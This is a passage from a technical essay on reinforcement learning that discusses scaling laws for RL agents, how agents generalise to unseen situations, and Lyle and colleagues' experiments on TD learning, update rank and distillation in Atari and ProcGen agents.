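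These laws leave out much of what happens in a run. Rybkin and colleagues average over random seeds and then replace each learning curve with the closest curve that never falls. The result can be used to predict how soon an agent will typically reach a score, but not whether its performance will later collapse. They also use the same algorithm throughout and retune it for each ratio, so the law describes well-tuned agents.

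*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits scaling laws to an actor-critic agent in two games with randomly generated levels, Starpilot and Craftax. The laws accurately predicted the performance of runs with up to a hundred times as much computation. Elo scores, which rate agents by comparing them with one another, were much easier to predict than average returns. In Craftax, the best model size didn't rise steadily with computation, so a trend that fits well overall can still miss reversals.

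Korkmaz (2026) shows in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* that the ranking of algorithms can change with the amount of data. A law fitted to one algorithm therefore doesn't show whether another will overtake it with more data.

### Situations the agent has not met

Two agents with the same score can behave differently in a new situation. If the cheese is in the corner in every training episode, going to the corner and going to the cheese are both policies with zero regret. Agents trained this way go to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. A scaling law for the score can't distinguish the two policies, but the regret landscape can, because the idealised learner favours the policy with the smaller λ when the regrets are equal.

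For a value-based agent there is an exact answer if its features stay fixed, as they nearly do in lazy training. Let K_tt be the tangent kernel among the states that the agent trains on, and K_nt the kernel between new states and those states. Lyle and colleagues' equations use the same TD errors to update both groups, so the changes in value must satisfy

ΔV_new = K_nt K_tt⁻¹ ΔV_trained

whenever K_tt has an inverse. In the w and 2w example, a learner that trains only on state 1 changes the value of state 2 by exactly twice as much.

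The targets don't appear in this formula. If a TD learner and a Monte Carlo learner start from the same network and reach the same values at the trained states, they also agree everywhere else. With fixed features, bootstrapping affects new states only by changing the values the agent learns at the trained states.

In deep networks the features do change, and TD seems to change how much an update to one state affects the others. Lyle and colleagues updated a network on one state at a time and recorded how its estimates for other states moved. They summarised the results by the *update rank*, the approximate number of independent patterns among these changes. A table has the highest possible rank, since each update affects only one state, and a learner with one parameter has rank one. In deep Q-networks playing Atari, the rank rose well above that of an untrained network in games with frequent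 rewards but stayed low in games where the agents found no reward. An agent that treats each state separately may be more stable, but what it learns carries over less to states it has not seen.

To test whether this affects behaviour, Lyle and colleagues trained new networks to copy finished agents on four Atari games. The copies, which were never trained on the early targets, were more likely than the originals to keep the same action when noise was added to the screen, and were more consistent on blends of two screens. Copying the agent's actions worked better than copying its values, and matched or nearly matched the original score in three of the four games.

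The copies also had fixed targets and began training with data from a finished agent, so the experiment doesn't prove that bootstrapping caused the difference. In a second test, on new levels of ProcGen games, copying improved the results in several games. The original agents in that test were trained with PPO, so it is weaker evidence about agents that act directly on learned values. For those agents, the evidence on new situations comes mostly from small disturbances to familiar screens, and it can't be used to predict which of two equally successful policies an agent will adopt.
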